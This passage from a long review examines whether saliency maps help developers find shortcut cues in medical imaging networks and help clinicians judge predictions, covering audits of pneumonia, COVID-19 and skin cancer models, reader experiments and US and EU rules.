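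Achara and colleagues varied how strongly sex was associated with disease in the training data, using chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs and brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease. Their correlations changed with the strength of the association and could distinguish local cues from diffuse ones. This is encouraging evidence that maps contain information about what a network has learned, at least when one compares many maps from several networks. But two networks can use the same region for different reasons, so agreement between the rankings does not prove that the tested network uses signs of sex.

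### Cues that nobody suspects

Achara's method requires someone to already suspect that the model uses sex as a shortcut. Developers usually hope that a map will reveal a shortcut they haven't thought of, which is harder. If only a few X-rays have a tag and the developer looks at maps of other X-rays, none of those maps can highlight the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can reveal a cue that the developer does not suspect. Using hand X-rays without the tag, they compared the maps of networks that relied on the tag with those of networks that did not. The guided backpropagation maps were very similar (0.75), so a developer would be unlikely to notice the problem from them. The other methods' maps were less similar (0.35 to 0.39), but two sound networks can also produce quite different maps. A developer with only one network would also have no second map for comparison.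 The team conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unsuspected cue. They advise anyone who suspects a cue to map images that contain it, for the class it may be linked to.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network that relied on a planted cue, people who saw only its predictions gave a median answer of 4. People who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, so the maps made them more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. Telling people about possible cues beforehand did not change the SmoothGrad group's median. Among the informed participants, only those who used TCAV rejected the network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures a network's reliance on concepts that someone has named in advance.

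*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how well explanations, such as saliency maps, distinguish networks that rely on a cue from networks that don't when the cue is unknown. It argues that explanations often contain a good deal of information about this reliance that people can't see.

Software can look for such patterns. Lapuschkin's team grouped the maps of a whole dataset by similarity and examined the groups instead of single maps. For horses, two of the four groups consisted of pictures with the source tag. For airplanes, an unexpected group appeared in the maps of the neural network, the model that had not relied on the tag. The network was using the strips that software adds at the borders to make a picture square, which were mostly plain blue in airplane pictures. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the maps by eye. They confirmed it by changing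 how the software filled the strips, which strongly affected the network's output.

This kind of grouping works less well for a cue whose position varies between images, because it compares maps mainly by position. Hinns and Martens point out that a watermark in different corners would probably fall into several groups. Looking at a network's internal layers may help find diffuse cues. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a transformer trained on chest X-rays with an artificial change in brightness. Grouping the images by internal relevance values put the altered X-rays in a clear cluster, but a search for unusual internal concepts in the same network did not isolate the change.

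In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) also examine the layers, without making a saliency map. They added the circular edge of a microscope's view to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset and trained ten networks. Their method estimates how much of the variation in each layer is associated with each item on a list of possible cues. The artifact's share of the variation in the final score rose from about 0% to 43% as it became more common in the training images. The early layers registered the artifact as well in a network trained without it as in one that relied on it, but the network trained without it filtered it out in later layers. The method needs images labeled for every cue on the list. It also reports how much variation the list leaves unexplained, and a large unexplained share can be a sign that an important cue may be missing.

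## Audits of medical models that relied on shortcuts

Unlike researchers who plant a cue, auditors of real medical models have to find the shortcut before they can show that the network relies on it. Saliency maps helped with this in some of the best-known audits, but others did not use them.

### Pneumonia networks that recognized the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. According to the labels, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

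The network did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals it was trained on, where its AUROC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Performance seemed to drop in Indiana because the network's AUROC on the two hospitals' combined data was a misleading 0.931. If one picks a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it from the combined data, about 73% of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so recognizing the hospital is enough to rank the pair correctly. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUROC of 0.861.

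Zech's team trained a second network only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Some of its heat maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network didn't need the token, because an average of 36 of the 49 squares in the heat map's grid were each enough for it to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

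These heat maps explain the network that predicts the hospital, so they show that the X-rays contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Later accounts have conflated the two networks. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis by DeGrave (2024), describes the case as a pneumonia model that inferred the hospital from such markers, which saliency maps helped uncover.

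The better evidence comes from an experiment without maps. Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, and trained a network on each set:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
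| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did at the two hospitals they were trained on, but they did no better in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the networks learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia, although it doesn't show which features they used to identify the hospital.

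Training a model at a single hospital doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient X-rays without error. Pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards, so a model could use the department to help predict it. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech's team noticed this only when they looked through the images.

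### Chest drains in patients already treated

Some shortcuts work at every hospital, so testing a model at a new one won't expose them. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain into the chest to let the air out. Wherever they do this, a network can recognize many cases by the drain.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this shortcut without a heat map. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. She then checked the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, a gap that the overall figure of 0.87 did not reveal. As with the asthma patients who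 looked safe because they had received good care, the network had learned from the treatment. It did worst on untreated patients, for whom a pneumothorax can be fatal.

A performance gap between two groups doesn't prove that a network uses a shortcut. In the same study, a network for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, probably because those are harder to see. Pneumothoraces without a drain could also be harder to see, since doctors may leave small ones alone. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) makes this explanation less likely. It reports that networks gave a higher probability of pneumothorax when the X-ray showed a drain, even in patients without a pneumothorax. Patients with drains also differ in other ways, so erasing the drain from an X-ray and running the network again would be a more direct test.

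A saliency map would have been a poor way to detect the network's reliance on chest drains. When the network misses an untreated pneumothorax, the X-ray contains no drain to highlight. Drains, when present, often run close to the trapped air, and a Grad-CAM cell 5 cm wide can easily cover both.

Oakden-Rayner's team also tried to find the problem automatically by grouping the pneumothorax X-rays according to the values in the network's last layers. Of the two groups they compared, the one with more errors had drains in 17% of its X-rays, and the other had them in 84%. Someone still has to look at the groups and notice that they differ in how often drains appear.

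### Ink around a mole

Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before they remove it. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested whether such markings affected a skin cancer network approved for sale in Europe. They compared its output for moles before and after the skin was marked with gentian violet, a surgical ink. DeGrave reports that the network relied partly on the ink.

This design avoids the weakness of the drain comparison because the mole is the same in both pictures. A consistent change in the output must therefore come from the ink or from some other difference between the photographs. A heat map that highlighted the ink would be weaker evidence, as the watermark experiment showed. The test doesn't show how the network came to rely on the ink, but presumably markings were more common on the melanomas in its training photographs than on the harmless moles.

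### COVID-19 networks and the corners of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many groups published networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset from 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH.

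DeGrave's thesis, which includes the study, reports that the network had an AUROC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources and 0.76 on X-rays from a region of Spain. Since guessing scores 0.5, the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The gap remained when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The team checked this because some of the Spanish patients might have tested positive without visible signs, which could have lowered the score.

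The drop in accuracy showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause, so the team made maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The baselines were X-rays without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. In one positive X-ray, they highlighted only the diaphragm.

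A bright marker might stand out on such a map anyway, so the team tested the markers directly. They swapped the markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first patient and rose about a million-fold for the second. At most four in 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The two changes also went in opposite directions, which would be unexpected if the network merely reacted to the images being altered. These figures come from one pair of images, and the effect could be much larger or smaller for others.

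The saliency map highlighted the shoulders, but it took a comparison of the images to suggest that their position mattered. In the positive X-rays, the shoulders tended to touch the top edge of the picture, and in the negative ones they sat slightly lower. When the team edited an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 to move the shoulders into the top corners, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold.

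This is probably the best case for using saliency maps in audits, because the maps suggested which experiments to run. DeGrave and colleagues go further and call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in clinics, partly because testing at outside hospitals can miss shortcuts. On images from new hospitals, networks could still recognize a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If COVID-19 is more common in men at both the training hospital and the new one, for example, a network could use signs of sex to predict it at both. Some of the remaining 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts.

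### Race predicted from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The networks' AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and the team tried to find out what the networks were using.

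The obvious explanations accounted for little of the model's ability to predict race from X-rays. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Saliency maps didn't reveal what the model relied on either, because no region consistently stood out. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the model's AUROC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. It may have fallen because those regions mattered or because covering them damaged the images, but either way the rest of the X-ray still contained information about race.

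Other tests showed that information about race is spread widely across the X-rays. The team divided each image into nine parts, and in most cases a single part predicted race almost as well as the whole image. Networks also did well on X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. If almost any part of an image is enough, a saliency map can accurately show the parts one network happened to use without showing a developer what to remove.

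The study shows that networks can learn race from X-rays when trained to do so. It doesn't establish whether a network trained to detect pneumonia uses race, and the same question arose with the hospital. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of race were less accurate with ultrasound videos of the heart, and suggests that its networks made them through known confounders. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

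### Why a map shows where but not what

A heat map has only one number for each place in the image, so it can't show which of that place's properties the model used. A red patch over a mole could reflect the mole's color, texture, outline or size, and a dermatologist would trust some of these much more than others.

A cue spread over the whole image is even harder to display. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes brighter X-rays, and a network's score is the average brightness of all 50,176 pixels. The gradient is 1/50,176 at every pixel, so a gradient map is a single uniform color. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel its own brightness divided by 50,176, so the map is a copy of the X-ray, with high values over the spine and the heart. Both maps describe the network correctly, but nobody would think of the scanner after seeing the first, and the second might convince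 a cardiologist that the network bases its score on the heart.

Real medical datasets contain cues that models can use as shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether one property differs between X-rays with and without COVID-19. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that the strength of the stain in a tissue sample can predict a patient's ethnicity, because laboratories stain differently and serve different populations.

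### Altered images that reveal the attribute

*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023; earlier version titled *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*) examined networks that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. A generative network altered skin photographs in ways that changed the classifier's output, and dermatologists described the differences between the versions. If the version with the higher melanoma score has a darker mole, dermatologists can report the change in color, whereas a heat map would only highlight the mole.

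According to DeGrave's thesis, the networks relied partly on detailed features that dermatologists also use, but many also relied on features with no apparent medical relevance, including photographic artifacts.

Altered images can be hard to interpret because the generator may change several features at once. In the COVID-19 study, a similar generator changed the lungs, the markers and the borders of the X-ray together. The classifiers' predictions reliably changed, but this didn't show how much each feature contributed. Measuring that requires editing one feature at a time, as the team did with the markers. The method also depends on experts being able to notice and name the change, so it may not help identify whatever reveals race on an X-ray.

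### Audits of newer and larger models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several on chest X-rays, including some adapted for medicine, and reports that a model can have good average accuracy but do very badly on particular findings. To compare demographic groups fairly, the audit used the same mix of findings and labels for each group. It also repeated the main result on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax, partly because the NIH labels count patients who have already been treated as positive.

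This kind of audit shows which patients a model fails, but not why. A model that misses a finding may be using a shortcut, or it may never have learned to recognize the finding.

Comparing groups also works only if someone has recorded the property that defines them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital records don't include subtle properties of the image signal. It also argues that grouping images by a network's internal values is unlikely to find these properties, since training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation. But a property that changes a network's predictions must also change its internal values, as the chest drains did. The change may be too small for the affected images to form a separate group.

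### How common shortcuts are

We can't estimate from these cases what share of medical models rely on shortcuts. The cases are well known because someone found a shortcut, and an audit that finds none is much less likely to become well known. Some of the datasets were also unusually bad, with all the patients who had a disease taken from one source and all the others from another, which few developers would do now. On the other hand, undiscovered shortcuts can't be counted, and many developers hardly look for them. DeGrave notes that groups who built COVID-19 networks published between one and three saliency maps each, and concludes that the extent of the problem is unknown.

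The same selection in which cases get investigated and published makes saliency maps look better at revealing shortcuts than they are. A map that highlights a hospital's X-ray marker makes a memorable figure. If a network relies on the marker but its map highlights the lungs, the map may reassure people enough that they don't investigate further. To estimate how often maps reveal or miss a shortcut, researchers would have to draw a random sample of models in clinical use, test all of them on images from outside hospitals and on the same kinds of edited images, whatever their maps highlight, and publish every result.

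## Experiments with clinicians who are shown heat maps

A developer who suspects that a network relies on a shortcut can edit the image and run the network again, but a doctor usually has to decide how much to trust a single prediction and map for a patient. To test whether the map helps, researchers give some clinicians the prediction with a map and others the prediction alone.

Experiments that show clinicians heat maps may measure accuracy, trust, or error detection. Accuracy is how often the clinician's final answer is right. Trust is how much clinicians say they believe the system, or how readily they follow it. Error detection means rejecting a prediction when it is wrong. Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance.

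An explanation can raise a doctor's accuracy without helping her catch the model's errors. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases, and seeing a heat map leads a doctor to switch to the model's answer in 5% of cases, whether the model is right or wrong. She corrects four of her own mistakes and gives up one correct answer. Her accuracy rises by three percentage points, but she catches one fewer of the model's errors.

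### Biased models and hospital clinicians

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (University of Michigan, 2023) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a bad model. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

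The clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, and their accuracy was 73.0%. For the next six, they saw predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians got advice from a hypothetical colleague on the ninth case.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. On one X-ray, its map highlighted the collarbones, the other bones of the chest and the spine, where low bone density can reveal a patient's age. The standard model's map for a patient with pneumonia covered much of one lung. The biased model's map was a good test case because it highlighted what the network used and looked medically wrong.

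The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Among clinicians using the biased models, those who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval: 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The maps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave a loss of about 4 points.

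Inexperience may be part of the explanation. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone who assumes that a model is sound may think highlighted bones mean that it has detected something subtle. Training might change this, but the experiment did not test whether it would.

### Four ways to explain a skin diagnosis

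In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared heat maps with other explanations in two experiments, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. In the first, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin conditions. Everyone judged 12 images with and without AI.

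The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays, all of which showed the network's diagnosis and its confidence. One showed nothing else, and the other three each added either a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis, right or wrong, and prompted it for an explanation. GPT-4V had no access to the network's reasoning, so its explanation could be plausible but could not show what the network had relied on.

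These are the changes in accuracy with AI, in percentage points:

| Display | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all cases | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
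| Language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Every display improved lay people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it by more when the AI was wrong. They still gained on average because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 images. If they had reacted the same way to an AI that was right only 60% of the time, all four displays would have lowered their accuracy. The language model's text had the largest effect, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Grad-CAM had almost the same effect as the prediction alone, so adding the heat map didn't persuade people much or help them spot mistakes.

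The accuracy of physicians' first diagnoses improved most when they saw the prediction alone. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's account from MIT, reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation. But the differences between the displays were not statistically significant, and Grad-CAM had the best result when any of the three diagnoses counted. The results give no good reason to think that heat maps improve physicians' accuracy, but they also don't show that heat maps lower it.

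Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions had almost no effect on physicians' accuracy. This is weaker evidence that physicians resist bad advice than it sounds, because their first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. But medical students given the same task relied more on the AI, which suggests that experience helps.

Participants saw the AI's answer either before or after giving their own, and this order may matter too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first, especially with the language model's text. Xu's team counted people as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. But each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, so at an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, some 70% to 80% of physicians who ignored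 the AI completely would also have counted as deferential. Final accuracy did not depend on the order.

A similar concern about deference arises in breast screening. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues that suggests radiologists should read the image unaided and write down their impression before they see the AI's.

### Heat maps and text on chest X-rays

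Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, examined when a heat map helps and when it misleads. They showed 80 chest X-rays to each of 85 doctors and medical students. For each X-ray, a neural network that was right 70% of the time suggested a finding. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map added, 20 with a short written explanation added and 20 with both added. They rated each finding as definitely present, maybe present or not present.

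Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. When the suggestion was wrong, readers with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a map alone and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The written explanations apparently led readers to accept wrong suggestions, and adding a map counteracted this.

Three radiologists had also rated how clinically correct each explanation was. An explanation could be poor even if the suggestion was right, or good even if it was wrong. Maps helped or harmed depending on whether the two matched:

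- If a right suggestion came with a good explanation, or a wrong one with a poor explanation, readers did best with a map and text together. They did 4.5 points better than with a map alone and 7.1 points better than with text alone.
- If the two did not match, a map lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

In one case, the network wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung, and its highly rated explanations misled readers into agreeing. A heat map could easily mislead them in the same way. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be pneumonia, fluid or blood, and a faithful map could highlight the same patch whichever of these the network predicts. Because the patch is really there, the map would seem to support even a wrong diagnosis.

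A map can therefore help a clinician catch an error if it looks wrong when the prediction is wrong. Jabbour's biased models met this condition, at least in the published example, but the maps didn't help much. The results may differ because Kayser's readers paid more attention to the explanations. Kayser's team asked them to rate how useful each explanation was, partly to make them engage with it, and doubled the pay of the best 20%. Jabbour's participants also had to weigh the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, so they may have spent less effort on the map. Neither experiment reproduced the interruptions and time pressure of a hospital ward.

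Kayser's participants also spent longer on an X-ray, on average, when they were given an explanation. The averages were 36.0 seconds without one, 39.6 with a map and 43.1 with a map and text.

### Boxes and other annotations

Many systems highlight part of an image without using a saliency map. A network trained on radiologists' outlines can mark a lesion directly, and researchers running an experiment can draw the mark themselves. Such marks show clinicians where to look but need not show what a diagnostic network relied on, so a study in which they help is not evidence that a gradient-based map would help.

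*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. Local explanations were boxes around the suspicious area, and global explanations were example images of the suggested disease. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Too much trust in AI?*, the researchers used more precise boxes when the simulated AI was confident. A real saliency map can be vague even when the network is very confident.

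Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that physicians were more likely to follow advice that came with a box, and that they decided faster. The researchers measured "simple trust" by how quickly physicians agreed or disagreed with the advice. Boxes produced more simple trust than example images did, whether the advice was right or wrong. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how useful physicians said the AI was or how confident they felt. Physicians didn't notice the change in their behavior, so asking them whether an explanation influenced them is a poor way to find out.

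Visual annotations improved accuracy in a trial of brain scans published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. An earlier abstract, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), appears to describe the same trial. According to the abstract, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees each examined 50 head CT scans for bleeding in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction and once with a prediction and annotations.

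According to the published figures in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), the AI was right in 80% of cases. When it was right and its advice included annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A reader who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would then be right 88% of the time. The readers also felt more confident but were not significantly faster.

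The figure of 1.84 combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, and leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong. The earlier abstract gives better evidence of the annotations' own effect. It reports that they reduced underreliance, which can only be measured against the session with a plain prediction, and that they helped most in difficult cases with bleeding. An annotation may simply lead the reader to a small bleed that is easy to confirm once seen. The abstract does not describe the annotations as saliency maps.

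In earlier work by Gaube's group, annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the performance of internal medicine and emergency physicians. Radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. This fits the idea that annotations mainly help physicians find the abnormality, since radiologists need less help with that.

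### When clinicians trust AI too little

Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice did more harm than following incorrect advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, which tested more than 300 medical professionals on tasks such as knee MRI and ECG reading, also found that ignoring the AI was a more common and harmful problem than overreliance. The AI raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although a shadow on an X-ray can lead to the same error in both the doctor's reading and the model's prediction.

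If underreliance is the larger problem, an explanation that makes a good model more persuasive will improve results. This could explain a finding in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, and their balanced accuracy was 79.1% with an unexplained AI and 83.8% with an explainable one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of diseased and healthy X-rays classified correctly. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased X-rays, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms, which implies that the share of healthy X-rays classified correctly rose from about 68% to 77%.

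This helps when the model is accurate, but the same persuasiveness does harm when the model is used on patients for whom it works badly. In a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better written rationales made readers more likely to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong.

### Trust and preference

Studies that measure trust often report better results than those that measure accuracy. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. Dermatologists trusted it more than an AI without explanations and felt more confident in their diagnoses. But according to Xu and colleagues, the study found no significant difference in diagnostic performance.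 A follow-up with eye tracking, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports better accuracy. The system's explanations name the features of a mole, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary heat maps.

The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* covers seven studies of medical imaging. Explanations increased trust in four of them and had little or no effect in two, and the seventh was inconclusive. More trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable. In Xu's experiment, Grad-CAM and the language model's text each significantly increased physicians' confidence, but neither improved first-diagnosis accuracy more than the prediction alone did.

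People may also prefer an explanation that misleads them, so a hospital that chose a display by asking its doctors could easily choose the wrong one. Kayser's participants ranked text first and heat maps last, below no explanation at all. They thought the model was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, although the same classifier made the predictions in both cases. Yet text most often led them to accept mistakes.

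### The dispute over explanations at the bedside

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue for thorough validation, which means testing a model on many patients, including patients from other hospitals, rather than relying on explanations of single cases. They also warn against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable. A heat map shows which area was important to the model's prediction but not what in that area was important, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves.

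Chanda and colleagues accept this criticism of heat maps and call the problem the interpretability gap. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the network used it, but the network may have used something else in the same area, such as a surgical mark. The team agree that validation is important, but reply that doctors also need a system whose reasoning they can understand, because a doctor is responsible for the diagnosis and will be reluctant to use a model she can't follow. Their solution is to name the relevant feature as well as show where it is.

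Naming the feature removes some of the guesswork, but an explanation can name a feature that the network didn't use. GPT-4V's explanations also named features, and they misled lay people more than heat maps did. The reply therefore needs evidence that the named features drive the prediction.

Another argument for explanations is that they help with audits. Testing at outside hospitals can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as relying on a chest drain, and DeGrave's team used saliency maps to decide what to test in their COVID-19 networks. This is a good reason for developers to use the maps, but it doesn't answer the objection to showing them to doctors, who can't edit the X-ray and run the network again, or compare hundreds of maps.

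Validation is limited too, because it can show that a model is right for 80% of patients but not whether a particular patient is among the other 20%. A heat map would be valuable if it separated the two groups, but so far the evidence that it does is weak. Kayser's readers benefited when correct predictions came with good maps and incorrect ones with poor maps, but nothing ensures that maps will follow this pattern. Jabbour's clinicians mostly did not benefit from the maps, even when the models were plainly biased. In an earlier comparison at two hospitals in Hanoi, the network's confidence identified likely errors better than its maps did.

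Jabbour reached a conclusion close to Ghassemi's position, telling MDedge that researchers should validate models carefully to find biased behavior before deployment and keep working with clinicians on what they need. Ghassemi has since coauthored the skin study with Xu, and in Zewe's article she warns that both AI and explanations can lead people to defer to a machine.

The evidence favors validation as the main safeguard. If a hospital also wants to show maps, it should test them with clinicians like its own, on cases that include a realistic share of wrong predictions. Without wrong predictions, the test can't show whether the maps help doctors judge the model or merely make them agree with it.

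### What US and EU rules ask for

US law does not require a heat map. Software that analyzes medical images can't use the exemption for decision-support software, so the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The FDA favors explainability in its draft guidance, which is not legally binding. A manufacturer still has to show that the device works, and a convincing heat map can't replace that evidence.

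The exemption matters more for models that use laboratory values and other records. A doctor can learn from a bright lactate cell on the map that lactate affected the score, but not how the model combines lactate with the other inputs or whether that combination is reliable for a patient like hers. The exemption requires that she be able to review the recommendation independently, and it is hard to see how she could do that from the map alone.

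The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale. Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret a high-risk system's output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Neither article prescribes a method of explanation, so a manufacturer could offer a heat map as one tool for interpreting the output. But Jabbour's results give reason to doubt that a map alone protects against automation bias, and a regulator could reasonably ask for a reader study.

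Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. It applies to a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not ordinary diagnostic software.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions made solely by automated means. Developers sometimes overstate this requirement. Chanda and colleagues, for example, write that under the GDPR, end users must be able to interpret every decision based on an algorithm. A diagnosis that a doctor makes after considering a model's output will usually fall outside the rule, unless the doctor in practice just adopts the output. Where the rule does apply, the information is for the patient, and most patients would learn very little from a colored patch on an X-ray about how the software reached its decision.
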